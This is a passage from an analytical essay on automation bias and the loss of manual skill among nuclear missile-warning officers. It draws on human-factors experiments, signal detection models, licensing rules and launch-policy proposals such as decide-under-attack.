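Eleven students accepted the aid's wrong diagnosis. Six of them had not opened all the readings they needed. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly recall what they had seen. Three of those four said the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the aid were right, but it was actually much lower. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid, and he couldn't give a clear reason for following it. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four had trouble recalling all the readings they had checked.

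The students who remembered a normal flow might have seen what the aid led them to expect, or they might have seen the low number and then misremembered it. The experiment doesn't show which happened, and four people are too few to establish how common the problem is. Still, the two experiments together make it hard to argue that people will catch a machine's error as long as they look at the data.

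The error rate also varied widely. In the first experiment, 43 percent of students with an aid accepted its first wrong diagnosis. In the second, 20 percent of those who had never seen the aid fail made this error, compared with under 5 percent of those who had already seen it fail once that day. Students who had seen a failure opened 97.4 percent of the necessary readings while the aid was working, and the others opened 92 percent. This difference in checking is small compared with the difference in errors, which again suggests that how people look at the data matters more than whether they open it.

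People also check less thoroughly when checking takes more effort. In the first experiment, students opened 97.6 percent of the necessary readings when they needed only two. The figure fell to 93.1 percent when they needed three or four, and to 91.1 percent when they also had to test the system by changing something. An officer who can check a launch report against one clear brightness curve will probably do so more reliably than one who has to search several screens.

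A warning officer may know her equipment much better than the engineering students, who had one day of training, and a report of nuclear attack would hold her attention in a way that a simulated valve could not. But she would have less time, and her readings might be far more ambiguous than the students'. The manual group's success also means that lack of skill was not the main problem in Berlin. An officer whose skill had faded would have that problem as well as the students' problem.

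It might help to hide the software's answer until the warning officer has judged the readings herself. Rieger and Manzey (2022), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids: The impact of time pressure*, found that time pressure made people's decisions worse and that an aid could reduce this effect only if its advice came after they had made their own assessment. An alert necessarily reveals that the software has found something, but the display could show the type of missile and the confidence level later.

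### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that an officer receives a false warning and has access to the raw data. She will catch the error this way only if three things happen:

- The error is visible in the raw data (probability 0.6).
- If it is visible, she examines the right data in time (0.8).
- If she examines the data, she recognises the error (0.75).

The officer's chance of catching the error is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.36. If her skill has faded so that the last factor is only 0.25, the chance falls to 0.12. If her console has no raw data, she can't catch the error this way, though she could still catch it by other means.

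The figures multiply, so a very skilled officer still can't catch an error that the data don't show. Even if she always examined the data and always recognised a visible error, she would catch only 60 percent of errors. She would have almost no chance of catching a good forgery at the sensor, but a much better chance of catching a software error that left the original readings intact.

For the Berlin students, the aid's error was always visible in the readings, so the first figure was 1. In the first experiment, 24 of the 42 students with an aid caught the error, so the product of the other two figures was 0.57. The invented officer's product is 0.60, roughly what trained students achieved with unambiguous readings. That may be generous for an officer with a noisy infrared signal and three minutes.

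Raw data add less when an officer can also catch false warnings by telephoning other sites. Suppose that the calls catch 70 percent of false warnings and that the two methods succeed independently. An officer with raw data and good skill would then catch about 81 percent, a gain of 11 percentage points over the telephone alone. With faded skill, the gain would be less than four points. But if no other sensor could have seen the missile yet, the calls might catch nothing, and the full 36 percent that a skilled officer catches from raw data would be a gain.

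### The cost of doubting real missiles

An officer who can reject false warnings can also reject true ones. Suppose that when she examines the data, she mistakes 5 percent of real launches for false alarms. Since she examines the data in 80 percent of cases, she will reject 4 percent of true warnings.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how many of the warnings are true. If 990 out of 1,000 reports of ordinary launches were real, she would catch three or four of the ten false ones and reject about 40 of the real ones. That would be a bad trade-off, particularly if some of the missiles were heading for people who needed time to reach a shelter.

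If 99 of 100 peacetime reports of a massive nuclear attack were false, she would catch about 36 of the false ones and have a 4 percent chance of rejecting the real one. With the same skill, she would now prevent far more errors than she caused, although rejecting the real report could be terrible.

The same conclusion follows more generally from signal detection theory. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* bases the person's criterion after an alarm on the probability that the event is real, given that the machine has reported it. An officer should therefore need much stronger evidence to dismiss a report of a single launch from a busy war zone than a report of 200 missiles on a quiet morning.

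An officer can also catch more errors by becoming more suspicious. In Gan and Gan's illustration, the organisation that detected 21.5 percent of errors when its checker first failed was wrongly flagging 5 percent of good work. If it flagged 20 percent of good work, it would detect 50.6 percent of errors with no improvement in skill. For a warning officer, good work would be a true warning, so flagging 20 percent of it would mean dismissing one real attack in five, which no commander would accept.

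According to *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, people tend to disregard imperfect automated aids even when the advice could help them. In Rieger and Manzey's experiments, the person and the aid together mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone. So if software identifies routine launches better than officers do, letting officers overrule it could make the final identifications less accurate.

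The harm from dismissing a warning of a real nuclear attack is harder to estimate. A president who received no warning might lose the chance to launch land-based missiles before enemy warheads arrived. Falcone and colleagues cite MIT simulations in which hundreds of Minuteman missiles would probably survive a first strike, so the United States could still retaliate. A missed warning would therefore be less disastrous for deterrence than Cold War planners feared, but people would still lose time to take cover.

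Much of this harm arises only if the officer must either accept or dismiss the warning. In practice, she might respond to an odd-looking trace by reporting medium instead of high confidence and telephoning another site. If that site can already see the missile, a mistaken doubt may cause a delay of only a minute, so she can be quite suspicious without doing much harm.

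## Can the skill be kept alive, and what does that cost?

A warning officer who never reads raw data on shift could still practise reading it elsewhere, but it is less certain that this would help her during a false warning on the job. Researchers have tried several remedies, mostly on students and pilots, but they usually measured how closely people watched a machine over the next hour or two. Very few have measured whether a remedy preserves a skill for a year.

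### Ten minutes of manual work

The simplest remedy is to give the task back to the operator from time to time. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested this in a flight simulation with three half-hour sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel while they supervised a machine that monitored the engines. In the middle of the second session, one group took over the engine task for ten minutes, then gave it back. In another group, only the people who had been monitoring poorly took it over. A control group left it to the machine throughout.

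For the first 40 minutes, all the groups caught few of the machine's failures. The two groups that then did ten minutes of manual work caught significantly more afterward. The experiment ended about 40 minutes after the manual work, so it can't show how long the benefit lasts.

Forty minutes was probably too short for these people to forget how to read an engine display. The manual work more likely revived their attention or reminded them what normal readings looked like. The result is therefore better evidence that manual work counters complacency than that it counters skill decay.

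Bainbridge had suggested something similar for plant operators, a short period of hands-on control in every shift. If managers found that "laughable", she wrote, they would have to provide simulator practice instead. Ten minutes would be less than 1.5 percent of a warning officer's twelve-hour shift. Nobody would want to switch off the software while a missile might be in the air, so the officer could instead work through the signal from an event the crew had already resolved, with the software's labels hidden. This would give her practice in reading signals, but it might do less for her attention to the live screen, because Parasuraman and colleagues' participants took over the live task itself.

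### Letting the machine fail in training

Telling people that a machine makes mistakes does not protect them very well. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research and concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, which affects experts and teams as well as novices. Experiments by Manzey's group in Berlin are a little more encouraging and suggest that people become more careful after experiencing a failure.

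In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey studied engineering students using a version of the group's simulated life-support system. They warned all the students that the automated aid might fail. During training, the aid missed two of the ten faults for half the students and worked perfectly for the rest.

In the test that followed, the aid eventually failed to report a fault. Of the students who had received only the warning, 80 percent did not notice the fault in time, compared with 18.2 percent of those who had experienced missed faults in training. When the aid missed another fault later, the two groups did about equally well, presumably because the warning-only group had now experienced a failure too.

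When the aid then gave a wrong diagnosis, about 74 percent of the students accepted it, and training with missed faults made no difference. Bahner and colleagues contrast this with their group's earlier experiment, in which the aid gave wrong diagnoses during training. Those students later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly but were no more watchful when it reported nothing. People seem to become suspicious of the particular function that failed. Only 23 students completed the later experiment, but the earlier one supports the same conclusion.

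If warning officers react in the same way, an exercise in which the software misses a missile will not teach them to doubt a false missile report. Trainers would need to include each kind of automation failure they want officers to catch, such as a false launch report, a wrong missile type or a track built from two unrelated signals.

The lesson might also wear off. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey describe in *Misuse of automation* how trust changed during the Berlin experiment in which students who had already seen one wrong diagnosis were much less likely to accept another. Their trust in the aid fell sharply after the early failure and recovered only slowly. None of the 22 students who then saw five correct diagnoses accepted the next wrong one, compared with two of the 22 who saw 20. That difference could easily be due to chance, and the session lasted only about two hours. An officer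 might see hundreds of correct reports before the software makes a convincing mistake, so she would probably need the lesson repeated, but these experiments don't show how often.

### Judging first

An officer could also record her own judgment of a signal before the software shows her its classification. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites research on anchoring, people's tendency to agree more with a system's answer when they see it before forming their own. Similarly, Rieger and Manzey found that an aid helped under time pressure only when its advice came after the person's own judgment.

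Judging first is an attractive way to keep a skill alive because the officer practises during ordinary work. The crew usually finds out later what the object was, so she also gets the feedback that Bainbridge thought necessary for learning. Nobody appears to have tested whether judging first preserves a perceptual skill over several years.

The main drawback is extra work. Bainbridge describes a study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made overall performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and then also had to check the computer. An officer who judges first would do much the same. Judging the nearly 200 missiles that Buckley tracked in October 2024 would have taken more than an hour at 20 seconds each. A crew would have to suspend the practice during a large attack or apply it to a sample of launches. Judging one launch in ten would have given all the crews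 combined about 100 judgments in 2020, nearly all of them of real missiles.

### Automation that adjusts to the person

In adaptive automation, software transfers tasks between itself and the operator as the workload changes. The software could give an officer more to do on a quiet night and less during an attack. Hilburn, in a chapter on adaptive automation and mental workload, writes that the evidence that this helps people retain manual skills is preliminary and comes mostly from control and monitoring tasks. Those tasks differ from interpreting a sensor signal.

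The US Army has since tested how such transfers should happen. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) gave 24 Army aviators a simple simulation in which they responded to lights, answered radio calls, kept a moving circle on a target and balanced fuel tanks. The aviators averaged about 2,600 flight hours. Software estimated their workload from the tasks in progress, took over a task when the estimate became too high and gave one back when it became too low. Sometimes it asked for approval first, and sometimes it made the change without asking. Its display either explained its state and reasons or showed very little.

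The aviators understood the situation better when they approved the transfers themselves. They also understood it better without the explanations, which increased their workload. Vogl and colleagues recommend that the Army leave such explanations off by default and provide them in training or on request.

This is a fair reason not to crowd an officer's console, but only weak evidence against giving her raw data, because the aviators' display explained the software, whereas an infrared reading is evidence about the missile. If she has to request the readings, she may also stop doing so, as Wickens's model of attention would predict. A reasonable compromise might be to show one brightness curve beside each launch report and let her call up the rest.

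Aviators who had approved the transfers spent less time looking at the automated tasks. Vogl and colleagues treat this as a sign of well-judged trust, but researchers who study complacency might treat it as a warning sign. The study measured workload, awareness and trust, so it doesn't show whether the aviators retained any skill.

### Rules that require practice

Some regulators require practice instead of leaving it to the employer. Gan and Gan describe the American rules for reactor operators and airline pilots. To keep an active licence, a reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts in each calendar quarter. An operator who works fewer must complete 40 hours of supervised shift duties before returning to the job. Reactor operators also take an operating test every year and practise specified abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary. An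 airline pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days.

These rules mostly use measures that are easy to count, such as recent landings or shifts worked. Casner's 747 pilots had presumably made enough recent landings to satisfy the rule, yet 15 of the 16 made a significant error when they had to navigate without the computer. A reactor operator could work the required shifts while automation handled most of the tasks. The annual test is more informative because the operator has to demonstrate an ability.

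Advice is weaker still when no one measures the results. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) noted an increase in manual handling errors and encouraged airlines to include more manual flying in training and normal operations. Three years later, the Transportation Department's Inspector General found that the FAA had no process to ensure that pilots trained to monitor automation also stayed proficient at manual flying, and that it was poorly placed to determine how often they flew by hand. The FAA therefore could not know whether airlines had followed its advice or whether the advice had helped.

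Applying the reactor rule at Buckley would achieve little. With Block 10, crews there adopted a schedule of four twelve-hour shifts followed by four days off. An officer on that schedule could meet the quarterly minimum by the ninth day without having read a single signal without the software's help.

### What a test for warning officers would measure

Gan and Gan propose to base the minimum on how many errors people can detect without the automated checker. For a warning officer, the test would need real launches as well as false signals, since otherwise she could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. Her sensitivity, d′, would be:

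d′ = z(share of false signals she rejects) − z(share of real launches she rejects)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations. An officer who rejects 50 percent of false signals and 5 percent of real launches has a d′ of 0 − (−1.645), or 1.645. To reject 90 percent of false signals and still only 5 percent of real launches, she would need a d′ of about 2.93.

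Gan and Gan estimate that a test with 100 cases of each kind would measure d′ with a standard error of about 0.25. That is precise enough to separate these two levels of skill, but not to detect a gradual decline in one person. Two annual tests would show a clear loss only if an officer's d′ fell by about 0.7. By then, an officer who once caught half the false signals would catch about a quarter. The average of 25 officers' results would be five times as precise if their errors were independent, so the Space Force might notice a decline across a whole squadron before it could detect one in any single officer.

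Testing an officer on 200 cases would take 100 minutes at 30 seconds a case. Finding 100 false signals with known causes could be much harder, because good software filters out most of them and crews may not keep the rest. Gan and Gan suggest planting known errors where natural ones are too rare, but the score would then measure only how well officers detect the kinds of error that someone thought to plant.

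The Space Force should also test the software both alone and with officers using it. Suppose an officer has a d′ of 1.645 and the software has a d′ of 2.5. If their evidence is independent and she makes full use of both, together they should catch about 91 percent of false signals. If they catch only 80 percent, she is adding nothing, because the software alone would catch that many. She may be making the same mistakes as the software or simply deferring to it. A commander would learn more from this comparison than from a record of training hours.

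A test that covered only signal reading would not show whether an operator cross-checks instruments. Five of Casner's pilots knew that something was wrong with an altimeter but didn't compare it with the others. An officer's test should therefore include some warnings that she can resolve only by consulting another sensor, and it should have a realistic time limit.

### Training for an attack that has never happened

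Bainbridge wrote that "unknown faults cannot be simulated." Warning crews have this problem with both real attacks and false warnings, because nobody has observed a nuclear missile attack and the next false warning may have a cause that nobody has seen. Trainers can replay old incidents, but an officer who has learned to recognise sunlight on clouds may not recognise a new kind of software error.

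Bainbridge recommends teaching general strategies, using events that the trainer knows about but the trainee does not. A warning officer could practise asking which sensors should have detected the missile by now, whether their data bypass the computer that raised the alarm, and what should appear next. These questions would have helped in 1979 and 1980, and an officer can ask them without knowing the cause in advance. They work less well when only one sensor could have seen the launch, and the officer then still has to read the signal.

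Some of this training can be done with simple equipment. According to Bainbridge, a very basic simulator can teach how a process behaves, and still pictures can train people to recognise some faults. People who must recognise a change over time need a moving simulation. Officers could therefore learn a rocket's typical brightness curve from printed cards, but would need a simulator to practise judging a track as it develops.

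Bainbridge also thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence. The Patriot crews' drills had this weakness, and exercises for warning officers could have a similar one. If every simulated attack is supposed to be real, officers would learn to confirm whatever appears, and if every one is false, they would learn to dismiss it. Trainers need both kinds, but no mixture can match real experience, in which every warning of a nuclear attack has been false.

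Trainers should not plant false attacks in the operational system to see who notices, because a simulated attack that reached live displays caused the false alert of November 1979. Another reason, from Bainbridge, is that operators stop trusting a computer if someone artificially makes it fail more often. A separate simulator avoids both problems but costs money.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the greatest investment in operator training. But an organisation that installs such a system has a financial reason to spend less on training.

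### Why a better checker can lead to less practice

Gan and Gan's model of an organisation that relies on both people and an automated checker explains this incentive. In each period, the organisation loses 15 percent of its human skill, which it can replace through practice or training. It also bears the cost of any errors it misses. In the long run, the checker is unavailable a fifth of the time.

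The model measures each source of evidence by how much it adds to the square of d′. People without special training contribute 0.25. Trained skill and the checker are added to that:

d′² = 0.25 + trained skill + checker

Suppose that trained skill is 2.46 and people wrongly reject 5 percent of good work. One more unit of skill then raises detection from 72 to 79 percent with a weak checker that contributes 2.25, but only from 99.6 to 99.7 percent with a strong checker that contributes 16. The gain is largest during an outage, when there is no checker and detection would rise from 50 to 61 percent. But outages are uncommon, so an organisation with a strong checker has less reason to pay for the extra skill.

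The table shows what happens when organisations with three different checkers choose the policy with the lowest total of training costs and harm from errors. The figures come from a model with illustrative assumptions, not from measurements.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors detected while it works | When it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
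| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | None | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

Over the long run, including outages, the organisation with the best checker still misses the fewest errors, 8.8 percent compared with 15 percent for the one with the worst. An organisation that bears only part of the harm has a further reason to neglect training. With the intermediate checker, an organisation that bears all of the harm detects 50 percent of errors at the start of an outage, while one that bears 30 percent of the harm detects 23 percent.

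The last column is not very reassuring for a warning crew. In the model, people start to rebuild their skill as soon as the checker fails, but a real officer has about three minutes and may not know that it has failed.

The main result depends on assumptions that may not hold at Buckley. It assumes that human skill adds independent evidence, but the officer and the software may be using data from the same satellite. It also depends on the permitted rate of wrong rejections. If that rate is below about 2.3 percent, as a commander might well require for real missiles, a better checker can sometimes make human skill more valuable. This happens only where detection is poor. If the checker and untrained people together could already catch half the errors, the organisation would still reduce training as the checker improved.

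Gan and Gan also calculate the cost of requiring an organisation to always have enough skill to catch at least half the errors without its checker. This requirement adds nothing to the costs of the two organisations with weaker checkers, because their people are already good enough. It adds about 15 percent to the costs of the organisation with the best checker, but its total is still less than half that of the organisation with the worst one. In this model, then, the cost of keeping people in practice is no reason to reject better software. With a minimum standard, the organisation also does not need to estimate how often the checker will fail, which would be little more than a guess for a false nuclear warning.

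People would need much more training to meet a stricter standard. To catch 90 percent of errors unaided, they would need about 3.4 times the trained skill that the organisation with the intermediate checker maintains.

Crews need the skill before a failure, because retraining takes time to work. If a crew loses 10 percent of its skill in each period and new training takes four periods to have any effect, the crew must start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.37 times, the skill it needs. This calculation suits a fault that everyone knows about, as in June 1980, when NORAD knew for days that something in its system was generating false missile warnings. If a modern crew lost its software for several weeks, it would be too late to start teaching officers to read signals.

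### Other sensors and specialist analysts

Gan and Gan acknowledge that an organisation may need little or no reserve of human skill if it has another good source of evidence or can safely delay its decision. For missile warning, the obvious source is a separate sensor site. Bainbridge mentions a proposal to show operators the most important information on directly wired displays and the detail on computer displays. The direct lines from the sensors in 1979 and 1980 served a similar purpose. A modern console could keep one such display for each type of sensor, so that an officer could compare the sensors' results without having to interpret a signal.

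Telephoning another site is probably the best protection against a fault in the central software, unless that site uses the same program or cannot yet see the missile. The people there also need to be able to read raw data themselves. If their software classifies everything for them, the two officers on the call can only compare what their screens show.

A small group of specialist analysts could keep the skill alive. If they examined every unusual signal, they would get far more practice than an ordinary crew member, and the Space Force could keep them in post for longer. But an analyst at home could not help with a three-minute assessment, so one would have to be on duty at all times. That takes at least four people working 42 hours a week, before allowing for leave or illness. The analyst would also read the same data as the crew, so would not provide an independent check on the sensor.

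Expert help might even weaken the crew's own skill. In Gan and Gan's model, a reliable analyst would have much the same effect as a better automated checker, because with either one the crew's skill would prevent fewer additional errors. Commanders would have less reason to maintain that skill, and losing two or three analysts could then leave nobody able to read the signals.

### Giving everyone more time

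A change in nuclear policy could reduce the pressure on the crew's first judgment. According to Falcone and colleagues, the United States adopted a launch-under-attack posture in 1979, which required Minuteman missiles to be able to launch within 30 minutes of a reliable warning. Planners set aside at least five minutes for the launch sequence, which left at most 25 for detection, assessment, communication and the President's decision.

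Falcone and colleagues prefer "decide-under-attack", a proposal by James Winnefeld, a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD. After a warning, the President could order a delayed strike and cancel it if the warning proved false. The order would remain in force even if the President died or lost contact with the forces, so the President would have less reason to launch before the warheads arrived.

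The evidence improves with time, without anyone having to read a sensor trace. Radars can detect any missiles that come into range, and eventually it becomes clear whether warheads have landed. An officer who began with only one satellite's report could, with more time, compare it with data from other sensors, as the crews of 1979 and 1980 did.

The most serious objection is that if a strike goes ahead unless someone cancels it, a communications failure could start a war. Falcone and colleagues concede that an attacker might fake a warning on several systems, provoke the order and then cut communications. They reply that the delay and alternative channels would make a mistaken launch less likely, because without a real attack, those channels would not have been destroyed. This is more reassuring about an accidental false warning than about an attacker who has also planned to disrupt the alternative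 channels. Requiring a second order before the launch would be safer, but it would remove the guarantee of retaliation if the President were killed.

The preparations could also frighten the other side. Falcone and colleagues suggest that a president might keep the bombers on the ground to limit this risk, but the other side might still notice missiles or submarines being readied. A president who doubted that the missiles would survive a first strike would also still feel pressure to launch quickly.

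The policy also might not give the officer more time for her first report, because the President would still want an early assessment as long as an immediate launch remained an option. In Falcone and colleagues' story, the sergeant can report the warning and then keep checking it without fear that a correction will come too late. That would be a real improvement, but he still couldn't see his raw data, so he would have to wait for evidence from elsewhere.
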